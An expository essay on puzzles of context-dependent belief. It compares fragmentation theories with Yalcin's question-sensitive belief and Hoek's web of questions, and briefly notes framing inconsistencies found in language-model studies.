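# Question-Sensitive and In-Between Belief as Alternatives to Fragmented Belief

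## What is the puzzle of context-dependent belief?

To believe something is to take it to be true, and philosophers of mind usually treat beliefs as standing states that help to explain what people do. But a piece of information often guides some of a person's actions and not others. The best-known explanation is fragmentation, the view that a mind's beliefs fall into separate bodies, which need not agree with one another or be available together. Seth Yalcin instead holds that people believe things only relative to a question. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that someone can partly match the pattern of a believer, and so be in between believing and not believing.

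*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) illustrates the puzzle with Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in apartment 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he groans, mutters that he knows this, and cannot produce the name. Both questions concern the same fact, that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, yet Jack could deliver a letter addressed to her but could not greet her by name through her door. Neither a simple "he believes it" nor a simple "he doesn't" describes all of Jack's dispositions, meaning his tendencies to act, feel or infer in certain ways in certain circumstances.

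Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, show something similar. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave models a short story in which someone wants to bring a small claims case against a national chain whose local branch has closed. In their printed example, the model answered "Yes" both to "Is this a courts question?" and to "This is not a courts question, correct?" The facts stayed the same and only the framing changed. Framing is how a prompt presents a problem, through its wording, answer options, stakes, assigned role or preceding conversation. The nine models tested were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the leading systems of 2026, and had to answer without reasoning first. A model's reports can also conflict with its choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) give the example of a model that puts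 an event at 60% and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. That bet is worth taking at any credence, or degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, above one third. They found such mismatches much rarer in the most capable models.

A language model is a large mathematical function. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and these stay fixed while people use the model. The input, called the context, consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message, all split into short pieces of text called tokens. From the weights and the context, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The next token is either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It is added to the context, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Many recent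 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning also becomes part of the context. Kim and colleagues always took the most probable token and put each question in a fresh context, so any inconsistency between the two answers about the courts must come from how the model responds to the wording.

### One set of worlds for every purpose

The classical picture of belief makes cases like Jack's hard to describe. It grew out of Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which interpreted knowledge and belief in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Logic*). On this picture, a person's belief state is the set of worlds they have not ruled out, and to believe a proposition is to have ruled out every world in which it is false.

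Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* tells a story that illustrates this definition. A friend was watching a film during a thunderstorm when the power to the house failed, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. Possible worlds can be sorted into four groups by whether the house has power and whether the computer works. The friend knew that the power was out, which eliminates the two groups with power. The friend also knew that the computer needs the house's power, which eliminates the group where the power is out but the computer works. In all the remaining worlds, the computer doesn't work. By the definition, then, the friend believed that the computer would not work, without having to infer it.

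More generally, the classical picture implies that people believe everything their beliefs together entail, because any such proposition is true in every world they have left open. This is called logical omniscience. Truths of logic and mathematics hold in all possible worlds, so the picture also implies that everyone believes all of them.

The same trouble arises when credences replace yes-or-no belief. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, imagine that Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and the answer is on a note within Watson's reach. Obviously he may look at it. But standard decision theory represents Watson by a single assignment of probabilities, in which every logical truth has probability 1 under the usual axioms. On that model Watson is already certain of the solution, so the small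 effort of looking gains him nothing.

Relaxing the axioms seems a natural remedy. Perhaps a sensible person must respect the obvious entailments (never being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny) but may miss the hard ones. Elga and Rayo prove that no single assignment of credences can work this way. Suppose that each sentence in a chain A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ obviously entails the next. Respecting each step means that credence never falls along the chain:

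q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

It follows that q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), so the person also respects the entailment from the first sentence to the last, however hard it is to see. Since long proofs consist of easy steps, a rule that requires people to respect each easy step also requires them to respect the entailment that the whole proof establishes.

Besides implying logical omniscience, the classical picture gives a person one belief state for all purposes, so that, as Egan puts it, every belief is "always on". But no single set of worlds can explain all of the friend's behavior. To explain why the friend climbed the stairs, the set must include worlds where the computer works. To explain why the friend slapped their forehead afterwards, and would have said "of course" if asked whether the computer needs electricity, the set must exclude those worlds.

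### Separate bodies of belief

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis described his own inconsistent beliefs about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. If we suppose for simplicity that each can run only east–west or north–south, there are four kinds of world. The belief that they are parallel leaves two kinds, one where both run east–west and one where both run north–south. The belief about the street rules out the second and the belief about the railroad rules out the first, so no worlds are left. On the classical picture, a person believes whatever is true in every world their beliefs leave open. Lewis would therefore have believed every proposition, including that Princeton is on the Moon.

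Lewis proposed that his beliefs had been divided into overlapping fragments, each consistent in itself, with different fragments active in different situations. In the simplified case, one fragment contains the worlds where the street and railroad both run east–west, and another contains those where both run north–south. The street and railroad are parallel in both fragments. The three beliefs are not all true in either fragment, so Lewis did not believe their contradictory conjunction. When he put the fragments together, he came to think that the street and railroad both run northeast–southwest.

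In Egan's telling, when someone asks Lewis the way north, he points across the street if he is walking along Nassau Street, and along the track if he is on the train. To get from the street to the railway, or back, he would walk at right angles to the one he was leaving. Each habit makes sense given one fragment. Egan borrows Yalcin's image of a person who steers by an atlas rather than a single map, with different pages guiding different acts.

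Egan argues against keeping a single map and letting it be inconsistent. He says nobody knows how a person guided by an impossible map of Princeton would act, and that Lewis didn't act like such a person anyway. Lewis acted sensibly, following one consistent map in some situations and another in others, rather than choosing directions at random or giving up. A theory has to capture this behavior. Egan's reply seems right to me as far as conflicting beliefs go, and it carries over to the power cut, where the friend's walk upstairs was reasonable for someone whose computer worked.

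A fragmented model must also pair each body of belief with the behaviour it guides, because someone else could have had the same two maps as Lewis but used each where he used the other. Place and time alone cannot settle the pairing. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker, who developed the fragmentation idea alongside Lewis, in which Ron, a shrewd but inarticulate chess player, plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice in the same room at the same moment. Stalnaker had allowed for this in a 1984 passage that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes, writing that a person might be in "two stable belief states" at once, each displayed in a different kind of situation.

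### Information listed by purpose

Elga and Rayo base their version of the puzzle on a comparison with phone books. An ordinary phone book lists people by name, and a reverse phone book lists them by number. Hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books because they could look up who had a given number, call that person, and use the name to win their trust. With only an ordinary phone book, they would have had to read through hundreds of pages to find the name. The two books contain the same information but make it available for different purposes.

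Memory, on this view, resembles the phone books, and an accurate description of a person has to list what information is available for which purpose. Elga and Rayo call such a list an access table. Jack's would begin like this:

| Occasion | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him an apartment number and asks for the name | Nothing relevant |

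In the full theory, each row holds a coherent assignment of credences, and a rational person does whatever has the highest expected value according to the credences in the row for the present occasion. The classical believer is someone who can be described with a single row.

Two imaginary eyewitnesses show why access tables are useful. One confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, yet helps the sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. The other does the reverse. Both are confused about the beard, and both believe that the man had a beard and also believe that he did not, so neither description distinguishes them. Neither witness is unsure, since both always act confidently. But their access tables differ, and the difference predicts what each will do.

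A theorist might try to avoid the rows by saying that Jack has no belief about 23-H until someone mentions Beatrice Ogden, and then acquires one. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack beforehand made the answer come so easily. If nothing did, then his memories are not part of his mind. If a stored memory did, the theorist must still say which questions lead Jack to recall it, and that amounts to a table again.

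Deciding how finely to divide the occasions is harder. If a table had a new row for every situation, it would merely list what the person does, which is the basis of the objection that fragments explain nothing. Elga and Rayo want rows fine enough to capture most of a person's rational dispositions but coarse enough to keep the description systematic.

Fragmentation also solves the problem of logical omniscience only in part, because each fragment still contains all the consequences of what is in it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* sets out an objection by Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang. Suppose a logician sees that one formula entails a second and that the second entails a third, but misses that the first entails the third. If both easy steps are available to her on a single occasion, the missed entailment is available too, because the credences for that occasion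 are coherent. A defender might answer that the two steps are never available together, but that is hard to believe of a chess player who has the rules in mind and the whole board in view and still overlooks the winning move.

### Content, storage and ascription

On the classical picture, the content of a belief, meaning what it represents, is a set of worlds. Elga and Rayo favour keeping it that way within each row, while Yalcin proposes changing it. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, describe the question-sensitive approach as turning belief from a relation between a person and a proposition into a relation between a person, a question and an answer.

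A theory of content can leave open how a mind stores and retrieves information. Lewis did not decide whether storage or use kept his fragments apart. Elga and Rayo say that the rows of a table need not correspond to parts of the mind, so two creatures with different brains could share a row. Fischer et al. (2026), by contrast, use fragmentation to explain how people come to hold incompatible sets of beliefs in memory without revising them. Bendana (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, defines it minimally, as selective rather than always-on access to information, and argues that even this definition is not neutral about the nature of belief.

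Behaviour alone does not show whether a system stores information in separate belief states. Stalnaker describes a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together they determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine cannot act on that fact until an engineer adds a third component that combines their outputs. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* uses the example to argue that limited access to information can result from how a system processes its representations, even if the system is not divided into separate belief states.

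The question of ascription, or when it is right to say that someone believes something, remains open even after the other two are settled. Lewis counted a proposition among his beliefs if it was true according to any one fragment. By that rule he believed both that the railroad ran north–south and that it ran east–west, and Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, despite his groans. Elga and Rayo reject the rule. They adopt Schwitzgebel's idea that ordinary people associate each belief with a cluster of dispositions, and they ascribe the belief when the person's table predicts enough of the cluster. Schwitzgebel's account of in-between believing bears on how much is enough and what to say of someone who falls short.

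With a language model, it is also hard to identify the believer. Smolin and Wilder list several candidates: the base model, an instance (the model together with one particular text in its context window), or something between the two, such as the model while it plays a certain persona. The same weights answered both questions about the small claims story, but in different instances. If the believer is whatever has the weights, one believer gave conflicting answers, but if it is the instance, two believers disagreed.

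## How can a belief be relative to a question?

On the classical picture, a person's belief state is one set of possible worlds, and on a fragmented picture it is several sets. Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, instead describes it as a collection of answers, each tied to the question it answers.

The idea is older than that article. Robert Stalnaker raised it in 1991 and quickly dismissed it. Yalcin set it out at length in his doctoral thesis, *Modality and Inquiry* (2008). He defended it again in 2011, and the working paper *Figure and Ground in Logical Space* (2015) preceded the article.

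The thesis starts from a gap in the fragmentation theory, which does not itself explain why a person's fragments of belief stay separate. Defenders usually reply that nobody has the computing power to make every consequence of their beliefs available for thought and action. Yalcin thinks this reply is on the right track but points out that a model built only from sets of worlds cannot express it. Everything true throughout a set of worlds has the same standing in the model, whether the person could state it at once or would need a week to work it out.

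### Dividing up the worlds

Yalcin's remedy is to make the possibilities coarser. People distinguish rough alternatives, such as rain tomorrow and no rain tomorrow, rather than worlds specified in every detail, and each alternative covers countless worlds. A tradition in the study of language that goes back to Charles Hamblin's work in 1958 identifies a question with this kind of division, called a partition, which sorts the possible worlds into non-overlapping cells that together include every world. Each cell is one complete answer. "Will it rain tomorrow?" has two cells, and "What day of the week is it?" has seven.

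A proposition p is visible relative to a question Q if no cell of Q straddles it. Every cell c lies either wholly inside p or wholly outside it:

for every c in Q, either c ⊆ p or c ∩ p = ∅

A belief state B is a function that takes a question and returns the cells, or answers, that the person has not ruled out. The person believes p relative to Q if p is visible relative to Q and true in every world in the cells that B returns for Q. B is partial, so it is undefined for some questions.

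Suppose Mira has invited Ann, Ben and Cal to dinner, and the only facts in play are whether each of them comes, which gives eight possible worlds. The question "Is Ann coming?" divides these into two cells of four worlds each, and Mira's state returns the cell where Ann comes. Relative to that question, then, she believes that Ann is coming. This entails that somebody is coming, but Mira does not believe that somebody is coming relative to the same question. The other cell contains one world where nobody comes and three where Ben or Cal comes without Ann. Because the proposition that somebody is coming is true in some worlds of that cell and false in another, it is not visible relative to the question.

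The question "Who is coming?" has eight cells of one world each, and every proposition about the guest list is visible relative to it. If Mira is sure of Ann and has no idea about the others, her state returns the four cells where Ann comes. Relative to this question, she does believe that somebody is coming. The table compares the two questions with an intermediate one, holding Mira's information fixed.

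| Question | Cells | Visible propositions | Cells left open | Propositions believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Ann coming? | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Which of Ann and Ben are coming? | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Who is coming? | 8 | 256 | 4 | 16 |

The numbers follow from the definitions. Any visible proposition is a combination of whole cells, so n cells yield 2ⁿ of them. A believed proposition must include all k open cells and may include or omit each of the rest, which yields 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. (The counts include the trivial proposition that is true in all eight worlds.)

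Mira's case also bears on the classical principle that people believe whatever follows from their beliefs. If a proposition is true throughout the cells a person has left open, so is everything it entails, however coarse the question. In that sense, belief relative to a question is still closed under entailment. But visibility is not closed under entailment, because a proposition can be visible while one of its consequences is invisible, as with "Ann is coming" and "Somebody is coming".

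### Foreground and background

Yalcin does not want to discard the consequences that Mira's question leaves invisible. In his thesis he imagines a driver, Clyde, who swerves to avoid a moose. Clyde has not thought about golf balls, yet it seems true that he believes the moose is larger than a golf ball, since otherwise he would not have swerved so hard. One merit of the possible-worlds approach is that it attributes many such beliefs to people without requiring a separate thought for each.

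Yalcin therefore distinguishes two grades of belief, foreground and background. Mandelkern (2026) quotes these terms from Yalcin's 2018 work in *Mind & Language*, a handout for a New York University course. Beliefs of both grades are true throughout the open cells. Foreground beliefs are also visible, and they make up the information available to the person. Background beliefs are invisible, so the person holds them only implicitly. Relative to "Is Ann coming?", Mira has a foreground belief that Ann is coming and a background belief that somebody is. The thesis makes the same distinction between "accessible" and "implicit" belief, and Yalcin presents it as a formal representation of availability, not an analysis of what the word ordinarily means.

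If a person's belief state returns nothing for a question, the person doesn't have even a rough answer to it. The thesis illustrates this with two men, Frank and Rem. Frank is leaving for Topeka when he glances at his umbrella, realises he has no idea whether to expect rain there, and comes to think that it might be raining. Rem lives in Rotterdam and has not thought of Topeka all year. Nothing that either man believes rules out rain in Topeka, so a single set of worlds represents the two men in the same way. It also represents Frank in the same way before and after the glance. But only Frank believes that it might be raining, and only after the glance. For Yalcin, the glance extended Frank's state to a question with a rain cell and a no-rain cell, and Frank left both open. Rem's state returns nothing for that question.

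Credences can also be relative to a question. Suppose that, relative to "Which of Ann and Ben are coming?", Mira gives 0.5 to both, 0.3 to Ann alone, 0.1 to Ben alone and 0.1 to neither. Her credence in a visible proposition is the sum of her credences in the cells where it is true, so she is 0.8 confident that Ann is coming. Relative to this question, she has no credence about whether Cal is coming. This differs from having a credence of 0.5, which would mean she had considered whether he is coming and found both answers equally likely.

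### The price of a finer question

Fine questions bring more into the foreground, but Yalcin's explanation for why people still use coarse ones is that fine questions are harder to represent. He measures this difficulty by the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells, which gives the number of bits (yes-or-no units of information) needed to narrow the alternatives down to one. Rounded up, it is also the smallest number of propositions needed to draw the partition. "Is Ann coming?" takes 1 bit and "Who is coming?" takes 3, since three propositions, one for each guest, generate all eight cells. A question with 81 cells has a logarithm of about 6.34, so it takes seven propositions to draw.

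On this view, deduction is a move to a finer question. Mandelkern quotes Yalcin's phrase for this, "dialing the resolution" of one's state of mind until the premises and the conclusion are both visible. Suppose Mira learns in three separate messages that Ann is coming, that Ben is coming and that Cal is not, and she wants to know whether the number of guests will be even. The proposition that it will be even is invisible relative to each question about a single guest, and even relative to "Which of Ann and Ben are coming?", because Cal could still change the total. To deduce it, she has to combine her three one-bit questions into a three-bit question, "Who is coming?". Her information leaves only one cell of that question open, and in that cell the number is even.

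Combining independent questions adds their bits and multiplies their cells. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions combine into one question of 20 bits, with 1,048,576 cells. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one cell, but a belief state may leave open any selection of cells, and recording an arbitrary selection takes one bit per cell, or over a million bits. Yalcin's measure is therefore best read as a minimum.

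But the measure does not track every kind of difficulty. Kipper and colleagues compare two questions about a chess game. Answering "What is the position?" takes about 133 bits, and a competent player can do it by looking. Answering "Is there a forced checkmate?" takes 1 bit, but the same player may fail to do it after an hour, even if they know a procedure that would settle the question given enough time. The obstacle here is the length of the computation, not the fineness of the partition. This is a serious objection to the explanation in terms of bits, because failures of logical omniscience are often of this kind.

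A second difficulty is that a person may be counted as believing too much relative to a single question. If Mira believes a proposition relative to a question, she also believes every consequence that is visible relative to that question. Yalcin calls this closure under visible consequence, and he raises this worry about it in the thesis. By the formula behind the table, someone with four logically independent beliefs, represented by one open cell out of sixteen, has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, foreground beliefs. A fifth independent belief would raise the total above two billion.

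Yalcin suggests several ways to soften this. People's questions might have very few cells. Relative to a question with six cells, a person would have at most 32 foreground beliefs, though Yalcin concedes that such a mind would presumably be radically fragmented. A question might also draw finer distinctions in some regions than in others. Having settled that Ann is coming, for example, Mira might go on to ask about Ben without drawing that distinction in the worlds where Ann stays home. Finally, availability might come in degrees, so that a proposition is less available the more complicated the formula needed to build it from the most basic ones.

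Kipper and colleagues argue that closure under visible consequence is wrong even where the number of beliefs is not the problem. Their character Chip believes that the three-digit security code on his debit card is 107. The proposition that the code is prime is visible relative to "What is the code?", because each possible code is either prime or not. Since it also follows from the code's being 107, closure implies that Chip believes it relative to that question. But he may understand what a prime is, and be wondering whether his code is one, without having worked out that 107 is prime. Yalcin could say that Chip's state is unsettled on a different question, "Is the code prime?". That would explain why Chip hesitates when asked, but closure would still imply that he believes the code is prime relative to "What is the code?".

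### The detective and the king

Two characters from Stalnaker's work have become standard test cases. One is an absent-minded detective who believes that the butler committed the murder. He has completely overlooked the chauffeur, and might change his mind if he thought of him. Does he believe that the chauffeur didn't do it?

Suppose the murderer acted alone and a detective believes the butler did it. On the classical picture, the detective also believes that the chauffeur is innocent, because the chauffeur is innocent in every world where the butler is the murderer. Yalcin says that the detective has settled "Did the butler do it?" but not the three-cell question of whether it was the butler, the chauffeur or neither. "Did the butler do it?" doesn't separate worlds where the chauffeur is guilty from worlds where he is innocent, since the cell where the butler is innocent contains both.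 The detective therefore believes in the chauffeur's innocence only in the background. On Yalcin's account, he doesn't have to carry over his old answer when he turns to the three-cell question, and he may find that he can no longer rule out the chauffeur.

A simpler example is King William's, which Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, traces to Stalnaker's 1984 book *Inquiry*. The king believed that he could avoid war with France. Any nuclear war is a war, so on the classical picture he also believed that he could avoid nuclear war with France. That sounds wrong, because William had no concept of nuclear war and so no view about it. In Yalcin's terms, William had settled whether there would be war. The worlds with nuclear war make up only part of the "war" cell, so the proposition that there is no nuclear war is true throughout the open cell but invisible.

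Partitions do not capture one difference between the two men. The detective could think of the chauffeur at any moment, and would grasp the possibility at once if somebody mentioned the chauffeur. William could not have grasped the possibility of nuclear war without first being taught a good deal of physics. Yalcin's thesis does not explain how a person's ability to make a proposition visible depends on the concepts the person has, and leaves that for later work.

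Both cases depend on possibilities that the believer has not considered, and Mandelkern asks whether explaining them requires a theory as elaborate as Yalcin's. He sketches a simpler one that keeps the classical picture's single set of worlds but gives a belief report a truth value only if the person is aware of the question at issue. If the person is aware of it, the report is true when the proposition holds throughout the set. The detective is unaware of any question that separates the chauffeur from other suspects, so the report that he believes the chauffeur is innocent is neither true nor false. Frank is aware of the question about rain in Topeka, but Rem is not.

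Mandelkern tests this alternative with the case of King William. Some people judge that "William believes he will not fight a nuclear war with France" is false, whereas the awareness theory gives it no truth value. Yalcin can make it false, but only by supposing that William's belief state returned cells for the question about nuclear war, including the cell where it happens. This is odd, since William could not have understood the question. If the only aim is to make the report false, a defender of the awareness theory could also count every belief report as false when the believer is unaware of the question, so William's case does not decide between the two theories.

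Jack's case separates Yalcin's account from the awareness theory, because Jack is aware of the question about 23-H that he cannot answer. Suppose each apartment has one occupant. The proposition that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H is then a cell of both "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" and "Who lives in 23-H?". On Yalcin's account, Jack's state can select only that cell for the first question and many cells for the second, so he believes the proposition relative to the first question but not the second. On the awareness theory, Jack has one set of worlds for both questions. If it contains only worlds where Beatrice lives in 23-H, he should be able to name her as the occupant. If it also contains other worlds, he should not know her address.

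The awareness theory also has trouble with inconsistent beliefs. Hoek notes that the awareness-based models common in computer science do not allow a rational person to have them. Lewis was fully aware of both the street and the railroad, so the theory would again represent his beliefs with a single set of worlds. Since those beliefs were inconsistent, the set would be empty, and he would count as believing everything.

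### Where two questions count as one

Since Yalcin identifies a question with its partition, two wordings that divide the worlds in the same way express the same question. Kipper and colleagues give the examples "Is the code among 101, 103, 107, …?", where the list includes all the three-digit primes, and "Is the code a three-digit prime?". Both have the same "yes" cell and the same "no" cell. Yet Chip might say "yes" to the first without hesitation and have to do arithmetic to answer the second. On Yalcin's account, he cannot believe the answer to one and lack a belief about the other.

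Necessary truths make the problem worse. The number 107 is prime in every possible world, so there is no world where the answer to "Is 107 prime?" is no. The question therefore has only one cell and takes zero bits to answer, and anyone whose state returns a cell for it believes that 107 is prime. More generally, every necessary truth is visible relative to every question, and people believe all of them relative to any question they have considered.

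Yalcin acknowledges this limit in his thesis. He distinguishes two problems. The problem of deduction is that people miss consequences of what they believe. The problem of equivalence is that people believe one proposition and not another that is true in exactly the same worlds. He offers partitions as a solution only to the first. For the second, he suggests that part of the solution is to replace possible worlds with something finer, a world paired with a sequence of individuals.

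Mandelkern thinks relativizing belief to questions still helps somewhat with equivalence, because two sentences with the same truth conditions can bring different questions to mind. "Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H" naturally answers a question about Beatrice, and "The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden" answers one about the apartment. These questions partition the possible worlds differently, so a theorist can say that Jack believes what one sentence expresses but not what the other does. This works only if the questions yield different partitions, which they do not in the case of Chip's list of primes.

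Other obstacles to recall are not differences between questions. Kipper and colleagues observe that Chip might remember his code on an ordinary day but forget it under stress or when loud music is playing. They add that he might pick it out from a multiple-choice list that includes "none of the above" when he could not have written it in a blank. Yalcin can explain the multiple-choice case, because a short list of options makes a much coarser partition than the thousand possible codes, so Chip's state can settle the question with the list and leave the open question unsettled. He can't explain the effect of the music this way, because the music changes what Chip can recall without changing the question.

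Teague argues in *The Problem of Closure and Questioning Attitudes* that a version of the closure problem also arises for attitudes such as wondering, so restricting closure by making belief relative to questions is not a satisfactory solution as it stands.

In other cases Yalcin's account makes people believe too little. Suppose Mira considers only "Is everyone coming?" and settles on yes. One cell contains the world where all three come. The other contains the remaining seven worlds, and Ann comes in three of them. So the proposition that Ann is coming is invisible, and Mira believes that Ann, Ben and Cal are coming without having a foreground belief that Ann is. Hoek regards inferring part of a conjunction from the whole as the easiest inference there is, so easy that a minimally rational person who believes the conjunction already believes the part. The definitions don't guarantee this,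 because they allow Mira's state to return any cells, or none, for "Is Ann coming?", whatever it returns for "Is everyone coming?". Hoek adds constraints across questions to guarantee it.

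## How do answers to different questions connect?

Yalcin's definitions allow a person to believe that it is 13 March, in answer to "What date is it?", and that it is April, in answer to "What month is it?". Hoek wants a theory on which such a person is irrational, but on which rationality does not require logical omniscience. He takes his standard from Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986). A minimally rational person, in Cherniak's sense, sees the direct consequences of their beliefs but may miss remote ones, and may have inconsistent beliefs as long as the inconsistency is not blatant. Hoek then has to say which consequences are direct and which inconsistencies are blatant.

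### The puzzle about closure

Hoek counts each half of a conjunction as a direct consequence of the whole. This rule looks safe because repeatedly splitting a conjunction yields only parts of the original, whereas the easy steps of a long proof can lead to claims that were not in the premises.

On the classical picture, though, this rule brings back logical omniscience. Suppose that p entails q. Then q is true in every world where p is true, so p and the conjunction "p and q" are true in exactly the same worlds:

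if p ⊆ q, then p ∩ q = p

The classical picture does not distinguish beliefs that are true in the same worlds, so if p entails q, anyone who believes p also believes "p and q". Since believing a conjunction means believing each part, they also believe q. For example, someone might think that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs and nothing else. The box holds 156 eggs in every world where this is true, so on the classical picture this person believes that there are 156 eggs, even without having done the multiplication.

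Yalcin in effect avoids the problem by denying that people always believe both halves of a conjunction they believe. Hoek instead denies that beliefs true in the same worlds are always the same belief. He takes the content of a belief to be a quizposition, which is a question paired with an answer to it. The conjunction of two beliefs answers the conjunction of their questions, which is the coarsest partition that draws every distinction either question draws. "The box holds thirteen cartons" and "The box holds thirteen cartons and 156 eggs" can then be different beliefs, because the longer one also answers a question about the number of eggs. Someone who has never considered that question has only the shorter belief, which does not have a half about 156 eggs.

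### A web of questions

Hoek defines one question as part of another if every complete answer to the larger question settles the smaller one. In terms of partitions, each cell of the smaller question is a union of cells of the larger. For example, "What month is it?" is part of "What date is it?", and "Is Ann coming?" is part of "Who is coming?".

According to Hoek's main principle, Harmonic Parts, a rational person with a view on a question has a matching view on each of its parts. They believe everything about the part that follows from their view on the whole, and nothing more. If Mira's view on "Who is coming?" leaves open exactly the four cells where Ann comes, she must believe that Ann is coming and be undecided about Ben. Because of the "nothing more" clause, if you know that Beth lives at number 22 but can't say whether it is 22 Broad Street or 22 High Street, you can't be sure which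 street she lives on.

"Who is coming?" is the conjunction of three questions, one for each guest. If Mira believes "Ann, Ben and Cal are coming" as an answer to it, she must believe that Ann is coming. But "Is Ann coming?" is not part of "Is everyone coming?", since answering "no" to "Is everyone coming?" leaves open whether Ann is. If Mira has settled only whether everyone is coming, Hoek's rules don't require her to have any view about Ann.

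Questions can also overlap by having a part in common. "How old are Alice and Bob?" and "How old are Bob and Carmen?" both include the question of Bob's age, so a rational person's views on them must agree on his age. Two questions with nothing in common may each overlap a third, so a change of mind about one can spread to the other through the shared parts. Hoek therefore describes a person's beliefs as a web.

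Hoek contrasts the web with the separate compartments of a fragmentation theory. A fragmented person can believe something in one fragment and its negation in another, so knowing what they believe never shows what they don't believe. A fragmentation theorist could stipulate that any two fragments must be consistent with each other, but Hoek finds this arbitrary, since one might equally require it of any four or five. In the web, agreement follows from the parts that questions share. He also thinks that few, if any, of an ordinary person's questions are unconnected to the rest. This is a conjecture about people, since his definitions allow a mind with two unconnected groups of questions.

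### Hidden and blatant inconsistency

In Hoek's example, Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that it is on Wednesday, but he has not put the two facts together. To find out whether he is free on Wednesday, he checks his diary, finds nothing, and concludes that he is. His beliefs cannot all be true. Yet it would be wrong to say that Joe believes the single claim "I am free on Wednesday, even though I have to go to Sarah's party that evening."

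Joe's three beliefs answer "Do I have to go to Sarah's party?", "When is Sarah's party?" and "What do I have to do on Wednesday?". According to Hoek, these questions do not overlap, so Harmonic Parts does not make the answers agree, and the inconsistency stays hidden. Now suppose Joe conjoins his beliefs in two ways, believing both that the party is on Wednesday and he has to go, and that the party is on Wednesday and he is free that day. These conjunctions give opposite answers to whether he has to go to Sarah's party on Wednesday. This inconsistency is blatant, and no minimally rational person can have both beliefs. In general, an inconsistency is blatant when beliefs conflict on a question that is part of each of the questions they answer.

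Beliefs can be inconsistent even when their questions overlap and their answers agree on every shared part. Suppose someone believes that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob, and that Cob is taller than Hob. Each belief answers a question about the heights of two men, and any two of these questions share one man's height. But "Hob is taller than Nob" leaves any height possible for Nob, and so does "Nob is taller than Cob", so the two beliefs don't conflict about his height. Hoek compares such beliefs to a Penrose triangle, a drawing of an impossible object whose corners each look possible. The case supports his claim that beliefs can be inconsistent without being in separate compartments, because each belief overlaps both of the others.

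In the simplified version of Lewis's Princeton case, which has four kinds of world, no two of the questions "Which way does the street run?", "Which way does the railroad run?" and "Are they parallel?" overlap. So Lewis could hold his three inconsistent answers at once without being irrational in Hoek's sense.

People find such inconsistencies, and draw new conclusions, by considering questions that connect their beliefs. Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, cites a survey in which one group of University of Arizona students estimated the yearly number of murders in Detroit and another group estimated the number in Michigan. The median answer was 200 for Detroit and 100 for Michigan, although Detroit is in Michigan. Hoek imagines a student, Mandy, who guesses 150 for Michigan and then remembers Detroit, which she knows had over 200. When she considers both numbers together, every possible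 answer to the combined question has at least as many murders in Michigan as in Detroit, so her knowledge of Detroit changes her answer about Michigan. She will now act on that knowledge in more situations, although she has learned nothing new about the world.

The right question may be small and still hard to find. Suppose Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? The answer is yes, which becomes clear once one asks whether Kate is married. If she is, unmarried Jack is looking at her, and if she isn't, she is looking at married George. But in a study by Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich that Hoek discusses, 86% of participants said that the information does not settle the matter. "Is Kate married?" would be about the smallest question there is on Yalcin's measure in bits, so that measure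 doesn't capture what makes this problem hard.

### From questions to choices

Stalnaker dismissed question-relative belief because he could not see how it would guide action in general. It seemed to suit people who staff information booths, whose job is to answer questions. Hoek replies that every choice raises a question. Suppose a dinner guest has to choose a wine without knowing what the host will serve. These numbers, which Hoek takes from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, measure how good each outcome would be.

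| | Chicken | Beef | Herring |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rosé | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The columns are the cells of the question "What's for dinner?". The choice raises that question because each option's payoff is constant within each cell. A guest who believes there will be no beef should bring white, which does better than red or rosé in both remaining columns. Red and rosé are then dominated, meaning that another option beats them wherever the guest's belief is true. Hoek's principle is that, in any choice that raises a question, someone who believes an answer to it is disposed to avoid the options that this answer makes dominated.

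Hoek's main example is Juliet, who comes home to a note saying that somebody called and sounded upset. A smudge covers all of the caller's number except the last four digits, 6300. She recognises Romeo's number and goes to his house. Nobody answers, so she goes to a phone booth, dials 212-529, and can't remember the rest. If belief were a general tendency to act on a piece of information, she would both have and lack the belief that Romeo's number ends in 6300. On his account, she can answer the question she faces when reading the note, "Whose number ends in 6300?", but not the one she faces in the phone booth, "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?"

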